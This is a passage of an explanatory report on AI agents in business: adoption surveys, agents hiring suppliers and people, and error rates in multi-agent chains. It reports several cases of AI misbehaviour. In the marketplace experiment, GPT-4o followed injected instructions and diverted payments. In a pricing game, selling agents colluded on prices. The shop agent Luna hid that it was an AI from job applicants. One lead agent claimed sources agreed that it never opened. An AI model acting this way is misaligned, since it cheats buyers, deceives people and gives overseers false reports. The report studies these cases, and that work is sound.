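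If a manager approved the suggestion, the register agent found the need but a person made the decision. The agent would have decided by itself only if it had defined the job, obtained the accounts and started the new worker without that approval. Anthropic doesn't describe an agent doing this. The evidence for self-directed hiring of digital workers is therefore one AI company's description of its own practice, in which people still assign the roles.

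### What the buyer of a digital worker must set up

Products that vendors sell as digital workers also leave much for the buyer to do. CollectivIQ, a Boston company, launched its Digital Direct Reports in August 2026. Each has a first and last name and a role, such as recruiter, project manager or executive assistant, according to *CollectivIQ launches AI workers for workplace roles* (Mitchell, 2026). Each remembers earlier work and can collaborate with the others. On a project team, one might follow progress in Jira, a task-tracking program, and write the weekly update.

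Somebody first has to choose the agent's role and configure its tools, permissions and knowledge. The product connects to common software, including Microsoft 365, Jira and GitHub. If a purchasing department kept its contracts in Microsoft's OneDrive, the connection might be quick, but a thirty-year-old contract database would presumably take more work. The department would also have to specify which actions need a person's approval and tell the agent which of several documents called "standard terms" is current.

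CollectivIQ first tested the product at Buyers Edge Platform, a food-service purchasing company whose leaders also founded CollectivIQ. The other named user is the casino operator Mohegan, whose director of purchasing said the company was "exploring" how AI could take over administrative work such as tracking suppliers. Neither example shows how long a company with no ties to CollectivIQ would take to go from buying a Digital Direct Report to relying on one.

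### The engineers who install AI

In 2026, AI companies wanted far more people to install AI for customers, whereas they would need fewer if AI installed itself. These workers, called forward-deployed engineers, work at customers' sites, connecting AI to their data and adapting it to their routines. The data company Palantir made the role well known, and AI companies have copied it.

Job postings for these engineers rose by more than 1,000% between January and August 2026 compared with the same months of 2025, according to *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley* (Fore, 2026). Postings for all technology jobs rose by 13%. The median advertised salary for these engineers was more than $188,000, about 30% higher than for ordinary software engineers, and some of these jobs at Anthropic pay up to $400,000. Paul Farnsworth, president of the careers site Dice, told Fore that companies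 struggle to connect powerful models to their own data, systems and ways of working.

The number of job postings is still small. Nazarova (2026), in *Forward deployed engineers*, counted just over 7,300 in the US in the first nine months of 2026. Elevenfold growth would mean there were fewer than 700 in the same period of 2025. Some of the growth may also come from employers giving a fashionable title to work that consultants already did. But demand extends beyond Silicon Valley. Lee (2026), in *The hottest new AI job*, reports a surge of vacancies in Singapore, where the engineers work inside banks, hospitals, ports and factories.

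AI companies have also set up businesses to do this work. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced the OpenAI Deployment Company, with more than $4 billion of initial investment. It agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting firm, to bring in about 150 experienced engineers and deployment specialists.

Its engineers will first look for where AI could be most valuable to a customer. They will then choose a few workflows with the customer's managers, and design, build, test and install the systems from inside the organisation. OpenAI's investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. If all of these businesses asked for help at once, each of Tomoro's 150 people would have to serve at least 13.

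Anthropic has a similar venture, Ode, with the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman. Ode has about 160 senior engineers and is part of a $1.5 billion project, according to *AI*, a newsletter post by Parekh (2026) that draws on the Wall Street Journal. TechRadar's *Who really needs Forward Deployed Engineers around AI?* reports that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has announced a $1 billion organisation to place thousands of engineers with customers.

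This hiring is good evidence that AI could not install itself in 2026, at least at large companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic have the best access to their own agents and a strong reason to avoid paying $188,000 salaries. The argument for faster deployment depends on skilled installers being scarce, and the hiring supports that premise too.

The hiring is consistent with agents helping with installation. If agents let each engineer serve more customers, projects that were once too expensive become worthwhile, and demand for engineers may rise even as each project needs less of their time. A rise in the number of rollouts each engineer completes per year would suggest that agents are helping rather than failing to automate the work, provided that the projects stayed about the same size.

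### Why Every hired more people

Every, a small company that publishes essays about AI and makes software, has had a similar experience. Its chief executive, Dan Shipper, describes it as being as reliant on agents as a company can be. In *We Automated Everything With AI and Tripled Our Headcount*, a May 2026 conversation with chief operating officer Brandon Gell, Shipper says there is more human work to do than ever. Every has grown from four people to about 30 since the days of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. That is more than a sevenfold increase, so the tripling in the title presumably refers to a shorter period.

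Shipper's explanation is that AI makes "yesterday's expert competence" easy to get. People at Every who aren't programmers now submit changes to its software, and engineers write essays. Much of this work is nearly right but doesn't fit the situation. Gell, for example, has submitted code without knowing whether it worked, and an engineer liked the idea but completely redid it. Every needs experts to correct such work and to write the rules and review steps that catch problems earlier.

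If Shipper is right, deploying agents creates some of the work it was supposed to save. Every is a poor test of this because it was growing fast and sells advice about AI to a growing audience. It might have hired even more people without agents. Shipper and Gell also discussed the software company ClickUp, which had just laid off around 22% of its staff, though Shipper suspected it was simply not doing well.

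Neither story is typical. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 95.7% of US businesses told the Census Bureau between November 2025 and February 2026 that AI had not changed their total employment over the previous six months. Another 2.3% said AI had increased it, and 2.0% said AI had reduced it.

### How many businesses use AI?

Estimates of AI adoption range from about a quarter of businesses to more than two-thirds, mainly because researchers count different things.

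The US Census Bureau surveys businesses of all sizes every two weeks. Until November 2025, it asked whether they had used AI in "producing goods or services" during the previous two weeks. It then changed the wording to "any of its business functions", which raised the measured share of businesses using AI from about 10% to about 18%. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Bureau's results by the consultancy Kent Applied, has the latest figure for all businesses. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six surveys at a time to compare businesses by size.

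Ramp, which provides company cards and bill payment, looks at what more than 85,000 of its US customers buy. It counts a business as an adopter in any month the business pays for an AI product. This misses free tools and employees' personal accounts, while Ramp's customers may be keener on new technology than other businesses. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries.

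The British government commissioned 3,503 telephone interviews for *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026). Ingham (2026) reports the main result in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs a separate survey.

| Measured by | Who is covered | What counts as adoption | Latest share |
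|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | US businesses of all sizes | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | 24.6% (September–October 2026) |
| US Census Bureau | US businesses with 250 or more staff | The same | 40.7% (average to October 2026) |
| Ramp | Its US customers | A payment for AI that month | 55.9% (September 2026) |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Active use, according to an executive | 69% (early 2026) |
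| UK government | UK businesses | Use of at least one AI technology | 32% (January–April 2026) |
| ONS | UK businesses with 10 or more staff | Use of at least one AI technology | About 35% (June 2026) |

Where earlier figures exist, all of these measures are well above them. The UK government's figure doubled in a year from 16%, Ramp's rose by 12.1 percentage points in a year, and the ONS figure has nearly tripled since September 2023. Growth in the US figure also seems to have sped up during 2026. The figure was 17.3% in November 2025 and no more than about 20% in early May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), so it gained at most about three points in those six months and at least four in the next five.

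A business that uses AI does not necessarily employ digital workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 57% of the businesses that used AI did so in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds used it only to help people with their tasks. Executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten saw no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. In Britain, the average number of AI technologies per business has hardly changed since 2023, according to the ONS.

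Spending is even more uneven than use. Among Ramp's customers that pay for AI, the median business spends $15.70 per employee per month, while the median business in the top 1% spends $9,567.53, about 600 times as much. A company running large teams of agents all day would probably be in that top 1%. According to Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026), Ramp began focusing on spending in June because the share of businesses using AI was getting too close to 100% to reveal much. That reasoning fits Ramp's customers better than US businesses as a whole, three-quarters of which told the Census Bureau they had not used AI.

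Few surveys ask about agents specifically. In the UK government's survey of early 2025, 16% of businesses had adopted AI, and 7% of those adopters used agentic AI, or about 1% of all businesses (Aktagon, *UK AI Adoption Research*, 2026). By contrast, *How Agents Are Accelerating the Next Wave of AI Value Creation* (Beauchene, de Bellefonds and colleagues, 2025) reports that 35% of organisations told the consultancy BCG and MIT Sloan Management Review that they were using agentic AI.

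Growth during 2025 may explain part of that difference, but the UK survey also included many tiny businesses, and "agentic" can mean anything from a scripted chatbot to a lead agent with a dozen sub-agents. Neither figure measures how many organisations have agents that create other agents.

Comparisons with future US figures may also be difficult. Since 19 October 2026, following an order from the White House, the Census Bureau has asked businesses about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". A business that uses a chatbot to write advertisements might not count it as super intelligence.

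### The obstacles businesses report

Many businesses don't adopt AI because they see no use for it. In the UK's 2025 survey, 51% considered AI irrelevant to their operations, according to Aktagon. The consultancy Spicy Advisory reports that limited skills were the second most common barrier in the same research. An agent that builds agents could help a company short of programmers, but it would do little for a business whose owner sees no use for AI.

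Companies that do want agents often have trouble with data. Martin (2026), in *Most organisations face data trust barrier to AI, Denodo study finds*, reports that in a survey of 850 executives, 67% of organisations had difficulty with data security and access controls for AI. Denodo sells data-management software, so it benefits from drawing attention to the problem, but the finding agrees with what Farnsworth told Fore. An agent might do the technical part of a connection in minutes, but someone must decide whether it may see, for example, salaries stored beside purchasing records.

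Beauchene and colleagues consider trust the greatest barrier. They recommend that a new agent begin in "shadow mode", where it only suggests actions and a person carries them out. It would then act with a person's approval, and later alone within strict limits. A department that wanted to watch its contracts agent through a full quarter of renewals would need three months, even if another agent had built the contracts agent in an afternoon.

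BCG's rule of thumb is that 10% of the effort in an AI project goes into algorithms, 20% into technology and data, and 70% into people and processes. If elapsed time followed the same proportions and agents reduced the first two parts to nothing, the project would be only 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4 times, faster. Agents could also speed up some of the 70%, for example by writing training material. The proportions are BCG's own estimate, and BCG earns fees for helping with people and processes.

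Newer companies have less to reorganise. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* uses payment records to track small firms by founding year. Of the firms founded in 2025, 10% had paid for an AI service within six months, and newer firms generally adopted AI faster than older ones. This fits Amodei's observation about start-ups, though founders in 2025 may also have planned their companies around AI from the start.

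### Has delegation made adoption faster?

None of these figures shows that delegation among agents has sped up adoption. The surveys count a firm with one chatbot subscription the same as a firm with a thousand agents, so they can't show whether the agents helped with the rollout.

The acceleration in the US during 2026 coincided with new tools for delegation. Claude Code gained agent teams in February, Sierra launched Ghostwriter in March and Anthropic released workflows in May. The rise was also a little faster than businesses had expected. Between December and May, 20% to 23% of them expected to be using AI within six months, and 24.6% were using it by early October. This is weak evidence that the tools contributed, because such forecasts have been wrong before. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew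 by 14%, according to a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper described by TechInformed. The forecasts had become more accurate by the end of 2025. Over 20% of businesses then expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

However, better models arrived in the same months, and the people closest to the data tend to credit the models. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* (2025) observed that the rapid rise in adoption in 2025 coincided with a large improvement in model capabilities, and that adoption stopped growing in November as the effect faded. Kaji gives a similar explanation for Rakuten. With earlier models, one wrong assumption at the start could waste a five-hour job. Claude Fable 5 checks its own work as it goes, so he can give an agent a whole task and leave it running overnight.

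Among businesses that use Ramp's token-tracking tool, the average price of a million OpenAI and Anthropic tokens also fell by 27% in the four weeks to 23 October 2026, while the number of tokens used across all suppliers rose by 37%. Cheaper tokens may have encouraged more use, but more use could also have lowered the average price. Suppliers discount repeated input, so agents that keep rereading the same material would push the average down even if no supplier changed its price list.

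Companies with teams of agents report large savings, but usually in the work the agents do once installed. Beauchene and colleagues describe a shipbuilder that used a lead agent and several sub-agents to design a component, cutting the design time by 80%. They don't report how long the shipbuilder took to install the agents, which had to work across more than 14 systems. They also estimate that a company can bring new AI products into use up to 50% sooner when its departments share tools and data connections. That supports the idea that one deployment makes the next easier, but people can reuse a data connection just as well as agents can.

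A supplier could isolate the effect of delegation by giving an agent-building agent to a random half of its new customers and its ordinary tools to the rest. Both groups would use the same model at the same price. The supplier would measure the weeks from each customer's first request to regular use, and separately record the time spent on building, approvals and staff training. Sierra, which has both Ghostwriter and older tools, could run this trial with its next few dozen customers.

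## Can an AI agent hire workers from outside its own organisation?

An AI agent can already find, bargain with and pay an outside supplier, and a few agents have recruited people for paid work. Most published cases are experiments, and there is little evidence that companies routinely leave a whole purchase to an agent.

### When is it worth buying from outside?

A company does better to buy work from a supplier when the supplier's price plus transaction costs is lower than the cost of doing the work in-house. Transaction costs, an idea economists associate with Ronald Coase, are the costs of finding the supplier, agreeing terms and checking the result.

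Six of the purchasing manager's forty contracts are in Portuguese. Suppose the department's own agent could translate them for $20 in model charges, but a bilingual lawyer would then need two hours to correct the legal terms. At $100 an hour for the lawyer, the total is $220. Another company's agent charges $90 and makes fewer mistakes, so a person at the same hourly rate needs only an hour to approve the supplier and check a sample. Buying the translation costs $190 and saves $30. But if a security officer first has to spend three hours reviewing the supplier, also at $100 an hour, the company needs ten such jobs to recover the $300.

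AI agents can make it cheaper to find outside workers and negotiate with them. They also make it cheaper to do the work in-house, because a lead agent can create another sub-agent for a few dollars. Hiring outside workers therefore makes sense mainly when a task needs something a sub-agent lacks, such as private data, a professional licence or someone to collect a parcel.

Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, a comment published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, ranks five conditions for deploying an agent, from easiest to hardest:

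1. People can explain the task to the agent.
2. The agent really tries to do it.
3. It can still succeed once other people and agents react to it.
4. It gets the information and help it needs from them.
5. Partners, vendors, customers and regulators permit it to act.

Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, considers the first two technical and the other three partly social. In one example, a car manufacturer's agent looks for a new component. Workers may hide how much time the component would save them, and managers whose careers depend on the choice will try to influence the agent. The agent might negotiate a 20,000-page contract that covers more contingencies than any person could understand, but somebody would still have to sign it.

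### One purchase, step by step

The lead agent with the Portuguese contracts first has to find a translator. Google launched Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard for messages between agents, in April 2025 and later gave it to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. A supplier publishes an "agent card" that describes what its agent can do. Other agents can read the card and delegate tasks without a person arranging the handoff, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations supported the standard by April 2026. Microsoft's *A2A v1 Is Here* (2026) describes tools for calling agents in other organisations.

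A2A doesn't have a common directory of agents with their prices and past results. Amazon and Google run marketplaces for agents, but these are mainly places for a company's staff to choose software.

Next, the lead agent has to check who the translator is. Since March 2026, suppliers have been able to sign their agent cards cryptographically, so a buyer can confirm who issued a card. The signature doesn't show whether the supplier translates well. When Google handed A2A over in 2025, it listed reputation, agent identity and delegated authority among the areas that still needed open standards.

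An agent with no record to consult has to judge a supplier by its behaviour. Anthropic tested a similar skill by having an agent make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four sources. One source lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet models fell to 62%, while that of Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. The agents could catch the liar because the reports overlapped and eventually contradicted one another, but an agent that buys one translation from one supplier has nothing to compare it with.

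The two agents can agree on the task and price in ordinary language. Making the agreement binding is harder, because an agent has no legal identity. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) lists the developer, the company that owns the account and the platform as possible parties to such a contract. A purchasing department could avoid the question by having people sign a general contract with the translation company first. The agents would then only place orders under that contract.

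The lead agent then sends the six files. A2A can transmit them, but it can't be used to determine whether the department is allowed to disclose them. The suppliers may have required the company to keep the prices in the contracts secret, so a person has to decide what the translator may see and how long it may keep that information.

Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to handle payments by AI agents, and in April 2026 donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for secure sign-in. AP2 uses "mandates", digital records that reveal any tampering. An open mandate sets limits in advance, for example up to $100 for translating six contracts. Once the agents have agreed on the order, the mandate closes and authorises one exact amount for that purchase. Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, calls the result a lasting record of consent. The latest version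 also lets an agent pay while its user is away. Google gives the example of buying tickets that sell out quickly.

Two FIDO working groups are still developing the payment standard, AP2, according to its documentation. Lumar, a software vendor that tracks such standards, rated AP2's adoption as "early pilots" on its *AP2* page in July 2026.

A mandate proves that the company authorised $90 but not that the translation was correct. The lead agent could ask a sub-agent to translate a few clauses back into English and compare them. The companies could also use escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the buyer accepts the work. If the agents disagree about a clause, people at the two companies have to settle it, because neither A2A nor AP2 provides a way to determine who is right.

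### How well do agents bargain?

*Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that 69 Anthropic employees let AI agents trade their belongings in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and might buy. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone, and the employees later exchanged the goods in person. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and participants rated the deals as fair on average.

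Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, and only one led to real exchanges. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model. For the same item, sellers with Opus agents got $2.68 more on average, and buyers with Opus agents paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20. The same broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus as the seller's agent and $38 with Haiku.

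Participants didn't notice the difference. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides. A purchasing department whose agent is weaker than its suppliers' agents could overpay by perhaps an eighth and have no reason to suspect it. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale.

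The experiment was also an easy test because the traders were colleagues with little reason to cheat, and they could inspect the goods when they exchanged them. Still, one participant's agent bought a snowboard identical to one the participant already owned. The agent had bargained competently but lacked this crucial information, which is the subject of Bryan's fourth condition.

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, tested agents in a larger, simulated market. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, gave up to 100 customers and 300 businesses an agent each. The customers wanted meals from Mexican restaurants or work from contractors. A customer's agent searched for businesses, asked about prices and features, and paid for the offer it preferred. Its score was

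*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

where *P* is the price paid and *V* is twice the average price of the requested items. *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. For a meal that costs $20 on average, an agent that pays $18 scores 40 − 18 = 22. If the customer required outdoor seating and the restaurant has none, the agent scores −18.

When the search tool gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total score for customers. Agents did worse with ordinary keyword search, and raising the number of results from three to 100 cut the total score further, by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search had found.

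Agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. They chose it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and hardly ever chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimated that answering first gave a ten- to thirtyfold advantage. In such a market, a translation agent that replied in a second would beat a better one that took a minute to read the contracts.

Some businesses in the experiment tried to manipulate buyers with invented awards, fake reviews, warnings about competitors or text disguised as instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. With GPT-4o, the fake instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest business.

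All these models are more than a year old, and newer ones probably resist manipulation better. More capable models may still favour first offers, though, because Sonnet 4.5 resisted manipulation best but was among the worst at waiting for alternatives. A company could address this by having the harness block any purchase until the agent has collected three offers.

Getting three offers helps a buyer only if the sellers compete. In a pricing game, Anthropic gave three to eight selling agents the same wholesale cost and told each to maximise its own profit. Agents that could message each other privately had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic then removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Three translation agents that run on the same model might give a buyer identical quotes.

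### Agents that hire people

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI safety, has let agents recruit staff for real businesses. It leased a shop in San Francisco, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some a job after a single call of five to 15 minutes, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. It sometimes disclosed that it was an AI only when an applicant asked.

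Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the two full-time workers Luna chose and guarantees their pay. In legal terms, the agent recruited staff for the company that runs it. Luna came closer to hiring from outside when it commissioned an artist to paint a mural. It also tried to hire a painter for the shopfront and picked one in Afghanistan.

Other parts of the business needed a person from the start. In SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson says staff signed the lease and helped with permits. Two doctors who visited in June couldn't buy anything because Luna was offline and nobody had authorised the shop assistant to take payment. They spent about two weeks arranging the purchase by email, and the mugs they ordered arrived broken.

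Luna also managed its workers poorly. One was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had lost track of its own attendance policy and recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look the policy up. People reviewed and carried out the decision. The shop had not made a profit by August.

Buying supplies caused similar trouble at the company's café in Stockholm. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) relays that the agent ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. When staff objected, it suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded.

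RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets agents hire strangers directly. Much of its early activity was publicity. The Decoder, for example, describes an offer of $100 to hold up a sign reading "An AI paid me to hold this sign". Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human* found one verified case of paid work, in which the head of an AI start-up checked files for exposed access keys. A $40 errand to collect a parcel in San Francisco drew 30 applicants, but nobody had completed it after two days.

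Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 jobs publicly visible on 20 February. The jobs had attracted 50,953 applications, and the median pay was $25. Requesters had marked 37 jobs as completed, but 35 of those showed no workers assigned. Another 48 had at least some workers assigned, though the listings don't show whether anyone was paid. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, did it and sent a screenshot as proof. The requester neither accepted the application nor paid.

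It is also hard to tell how many of the requesters were agents. About a third of the jobs (99 of 303) arrived through interfaces that software can use, but a person could have written that software. The site's own labels don't help either, since it classed the requesters of all 99 jobs as human.

RentAHuman had grown by the end of May. For *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) collected 981 listings, almost all from RentAHuman. Two rival sites had one listing between them. YeckehZaare judged that 779 of the 981 advertised real tasks. Only 72 of those 779 were labelled as coming from an agent or bot, and these came from 20 displayed names. Requesters had already cancelled 531 of the 981 listings.

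The listings also show how buyers try to check strangers' work. Of the 779 tasks, 37% required a photograph as proof and 31% required proof of the worker's identity. These requirements shift part of the burden of checking onto workers, who may have to reveal an address or a face for a small fee. YeckehZaare could not observe submissions or payments, so the study measures what buyers asked for, not completed work.

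RentAHuman gives a more positive account on a page published by the start-up investor Y Combinator. The company describes live projects that include collecting data for AI and robotics firms and running a laundromat managed by AI, but the page doesn't include the number of completed jobs.

People may be less willing to help an agent when no money is involved. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in August 2026 that many of the company's staff connect their ChatGPT to Slack. He said that people "really don't like" it when a coworker's ChatGPT asks them for help, even with a task they would gladly do for the coworker (quoted in Willison, 2026). This is one executive's impression, but his company's staff use agents constantly.

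Colleagues often help one another as a favour, which an agent can't return. A stranger on RentAHuman expects $25 instead, and the thousands of applications suggest that many people will work for that, although some may not realise that an agent is paying. If Brockman's observation holds elsewhere, a company that lets agents ask staff for help may lose some of the goodwill that gets small jobs done quickly.

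### Does hiring add anything to spawning?

Companies' agents probably still rarely hire outside workers. The Linux Foundation reports that companies in several industries use A2A in production, but it counts supporting organisations, not purchases. Two firms with an existing contract can also exchange messages through A2A without either hiring anyone new. Reid and colleagues found organisations that had not deliberately connected even their own agents across business functions, and such organisations are unlikely to be hiring strangers' agents.

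So far, hiring has therefore sped up deployment little more than spawning sub-agents does alone. It could help more where a company's own agents lack specialist knowledge. Suppose that, in the hypothetical rollout where agents cut integration to 2.4 weeks, they spend one of those weeks working out how an obscure accounting system stores its records. If the vendor's agent could explain this in a day, hiring it would save most of that week.

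The time saved depends on whether the company has already approved the supplier. A new supplier might need a four-week security review, which would delay the rollout by far more than its agent could save. A company that has used the accounting system for years has probably completed that review, although its lawyers may want new terms before an agent can read the records.

Physical work is a clearer case. If half of the department's contracts are on paper in a storeroom, no number of sub-agents can read them until somebody scans them. An agent could hire a person to scan them the same afternoon, if someone at the company is willing to let that person into the storeroom.

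## How reliable is work that passes through many agents?

Even a small error rate can spoil a long job, because each agent builds on what earlier agents produced. Another agent can catch errors, but only if it doesn't make the same ones.

### Errors in a chain of steps

Suppose a job takes 20 steps, each of which relies on the one before, and agents get each step right 95% of the time. The chance that all 20 steps are right is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Now suppose a checker reviews every step and repairs nine errors in ten. The error rate per step falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the job succeeds 90% of the time. If the checker tends to miss the same errors as the worker and repairs only half of them, the job succeeds 60% of the time.

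In general, if agents get a share *e* of steps wrong and the checker repairs a share *c* of those errors, the chance that all *n* steps end up right is

(1 − *e*(1 − *c*))ⁿ

The formula assumes that every step is equally hard, that errors are unrelated, that one uncorrected error ruins the job and that the checker never damages correct work. When these assumptions fail, the success rate can be much higher or lower. For example, agents might make no errors in half of the jobs but get 10% of steps wrong in the other half, perhaps because those jobs involve bad scans. They would still get 95% of steps right on average, but 56% of jobs would succeed without any checker. By contrast, if the checker that repairs nine errors in ten also spoils one correct step in a hundred, success falls from 90% to 75%.

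Errors do less damage in parallel work than in a chain. If 40 sub-agents each read one contract and fill in one row of a register, and each is right 95% of the time, the chance that every row is correct is only 13%, but on average 38 rows are. The purchasing manager can use those 38 if somebody can work out which two are wrong.

A company could also have several agents do each step and take the majority answer. With three agents whose errors are unrelated, the 20-step job would succeed 86% of the time. But copies of one model often make the same mistake. If half of each agent's errors are ones that every copy makes, three copies would succeed 58% of the time, and even a thousand copies couldn't do better than 60%, because they would all vote for the shared errors.

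| Arrangement | Chance that all 20 steps are right |
|---|---|
| One agent, no check | 36% |
| Three agents vote, errors unrelated | 86% |
| Three agents vote, half of errors shared | 58% |
| Any number of agents vote, half of errors shared | 60% at most |
| One agent, and a checker that repairs half of errors | 60% |
| One agent, and a checker that repairs nine in ten | 90% |

One good checker therefore does more for this job than any number of extra copies that share half of their errors.

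### Do agents make the same mistakes?

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The study measured both accuracy on a single try and the chance that a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in all.

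The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on one try, but averaged 86% on the stricter measure. Small differences between models on one try became large on the stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91% on one try, about seven points behind GPT-6.2 Astra, but 63% on the stricter measure, where GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92%. The Google researchers kept only questions that at least one model got wrong during development, so models are probably more reliable on ordinary easy questions.

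Within a single model, failures on similar questions were almost unrelated, as the formula assumes. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on the stricter measure, and it would have scored 77.4% if its failures had been completely unrelated. Multiplying the success rates of the steps may therefore give a reasonable first estimate of overall reliability, at least for simple questions that a model answers without tools.

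Different models, however, tended to fail on the same questions. In groups of question variants where at least three models failed, the hardest variant accounted for 61% of the failed attempts on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had fallen on a random variant. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. A company that uses one vendor's model to check another's therefore gets a less independent check than it might expect.

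On average, about half of the shortfall on the stricter measure came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts. Asking the same model again, or taking a vote among copies of it, would fix few of those errors.

A person may be a more independent checker. When Kelly and colleagues had people answer the questions without tools, people got the original question in each group right 91% of the time, less often than the best models. But people did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and found it easy to count objects and read text in images, which models did badly. Across 19 kinds of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. The comparison is rough because the human and model scores came from overlapping but different sets of questions. Still, a person who makes more errors than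 an agent can be a useful checker if the errors are different. In the contracts job, people's time is probably best spent on the bad scans.

Copies of one model also make similar choices when there is no right answer. In the August 2026 study that included the flaw-search and game-building experiments, Anthropic started 30 agents at once on a shared programming project. Eighteen gave their separate version of the code the same name. When each agent in a group had to create "something impressive" on its own, more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another.

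Agents this similar can overload a shared system. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents sent up to 30 requests a second, and in one run the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million. A purchasing department could have the same trouble if forty sub-agents all queried its old contract database at once. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and some will run on other companies' models.

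### Do agents check one another?

In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, which used records of failed jobs to identify 14 kinds of failure in three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that an analysis of more than 200 records attributed 42% of failures to how people had specified the system, 37% to poor coordination between agents and 21% to inadequate checking of the result. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that the taxonomy's collection covers 1,642 records from seven systems. The same paper links each group of failures to a place where a check could go: the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs between agents, and the test of whether the job is finished.

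Checking failures were the smallest group, but they may do the most damage. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same taxonomy to agents that investigate the causes of problems. Checking failures made up 23.5% of those agents' failures and strongly predicted that the whole task would fail. If the last check misses an error, no later step can correct it before it reaches the customer.

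*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues, who argued that better models alone wouldn't solve these problems, because even an organisation of capable people can fail if its structure is bad. Models have improved a lot since they wrote this, so newer evidence is a better test of their claim.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked together but acted for different people or organisations. Each agent had its own files and permissions, and some had opposing interests, such as a buyer's agent and a seller's. The researchers, many of them at Salesforce, tested mid-2026 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 488 scenarios in law, sales, security and other fields.

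The researchers found no case in any of these runs where an agent, on its own initiative, checked another agent's factual claim against a source. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but they didn't reopen the document the numbers came from. One lead agent wrote that "four distinct outlets" agreed on a point, though it had opened none of them. In a legal case, an agent reported that nobody had provided an expert's report, but another agent, which it had never contacted, had the file.

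Whether agents contacted one another depended mostly on how people worded the task. If the instructions named the agent that held a missing document, the lead agent asked for it. If they didn't, the lead agent often contacted no one, even though it could consult a directory of the other agents. When it did ask for help, it often submitted its work before the replies arrived, more so in larger teams.

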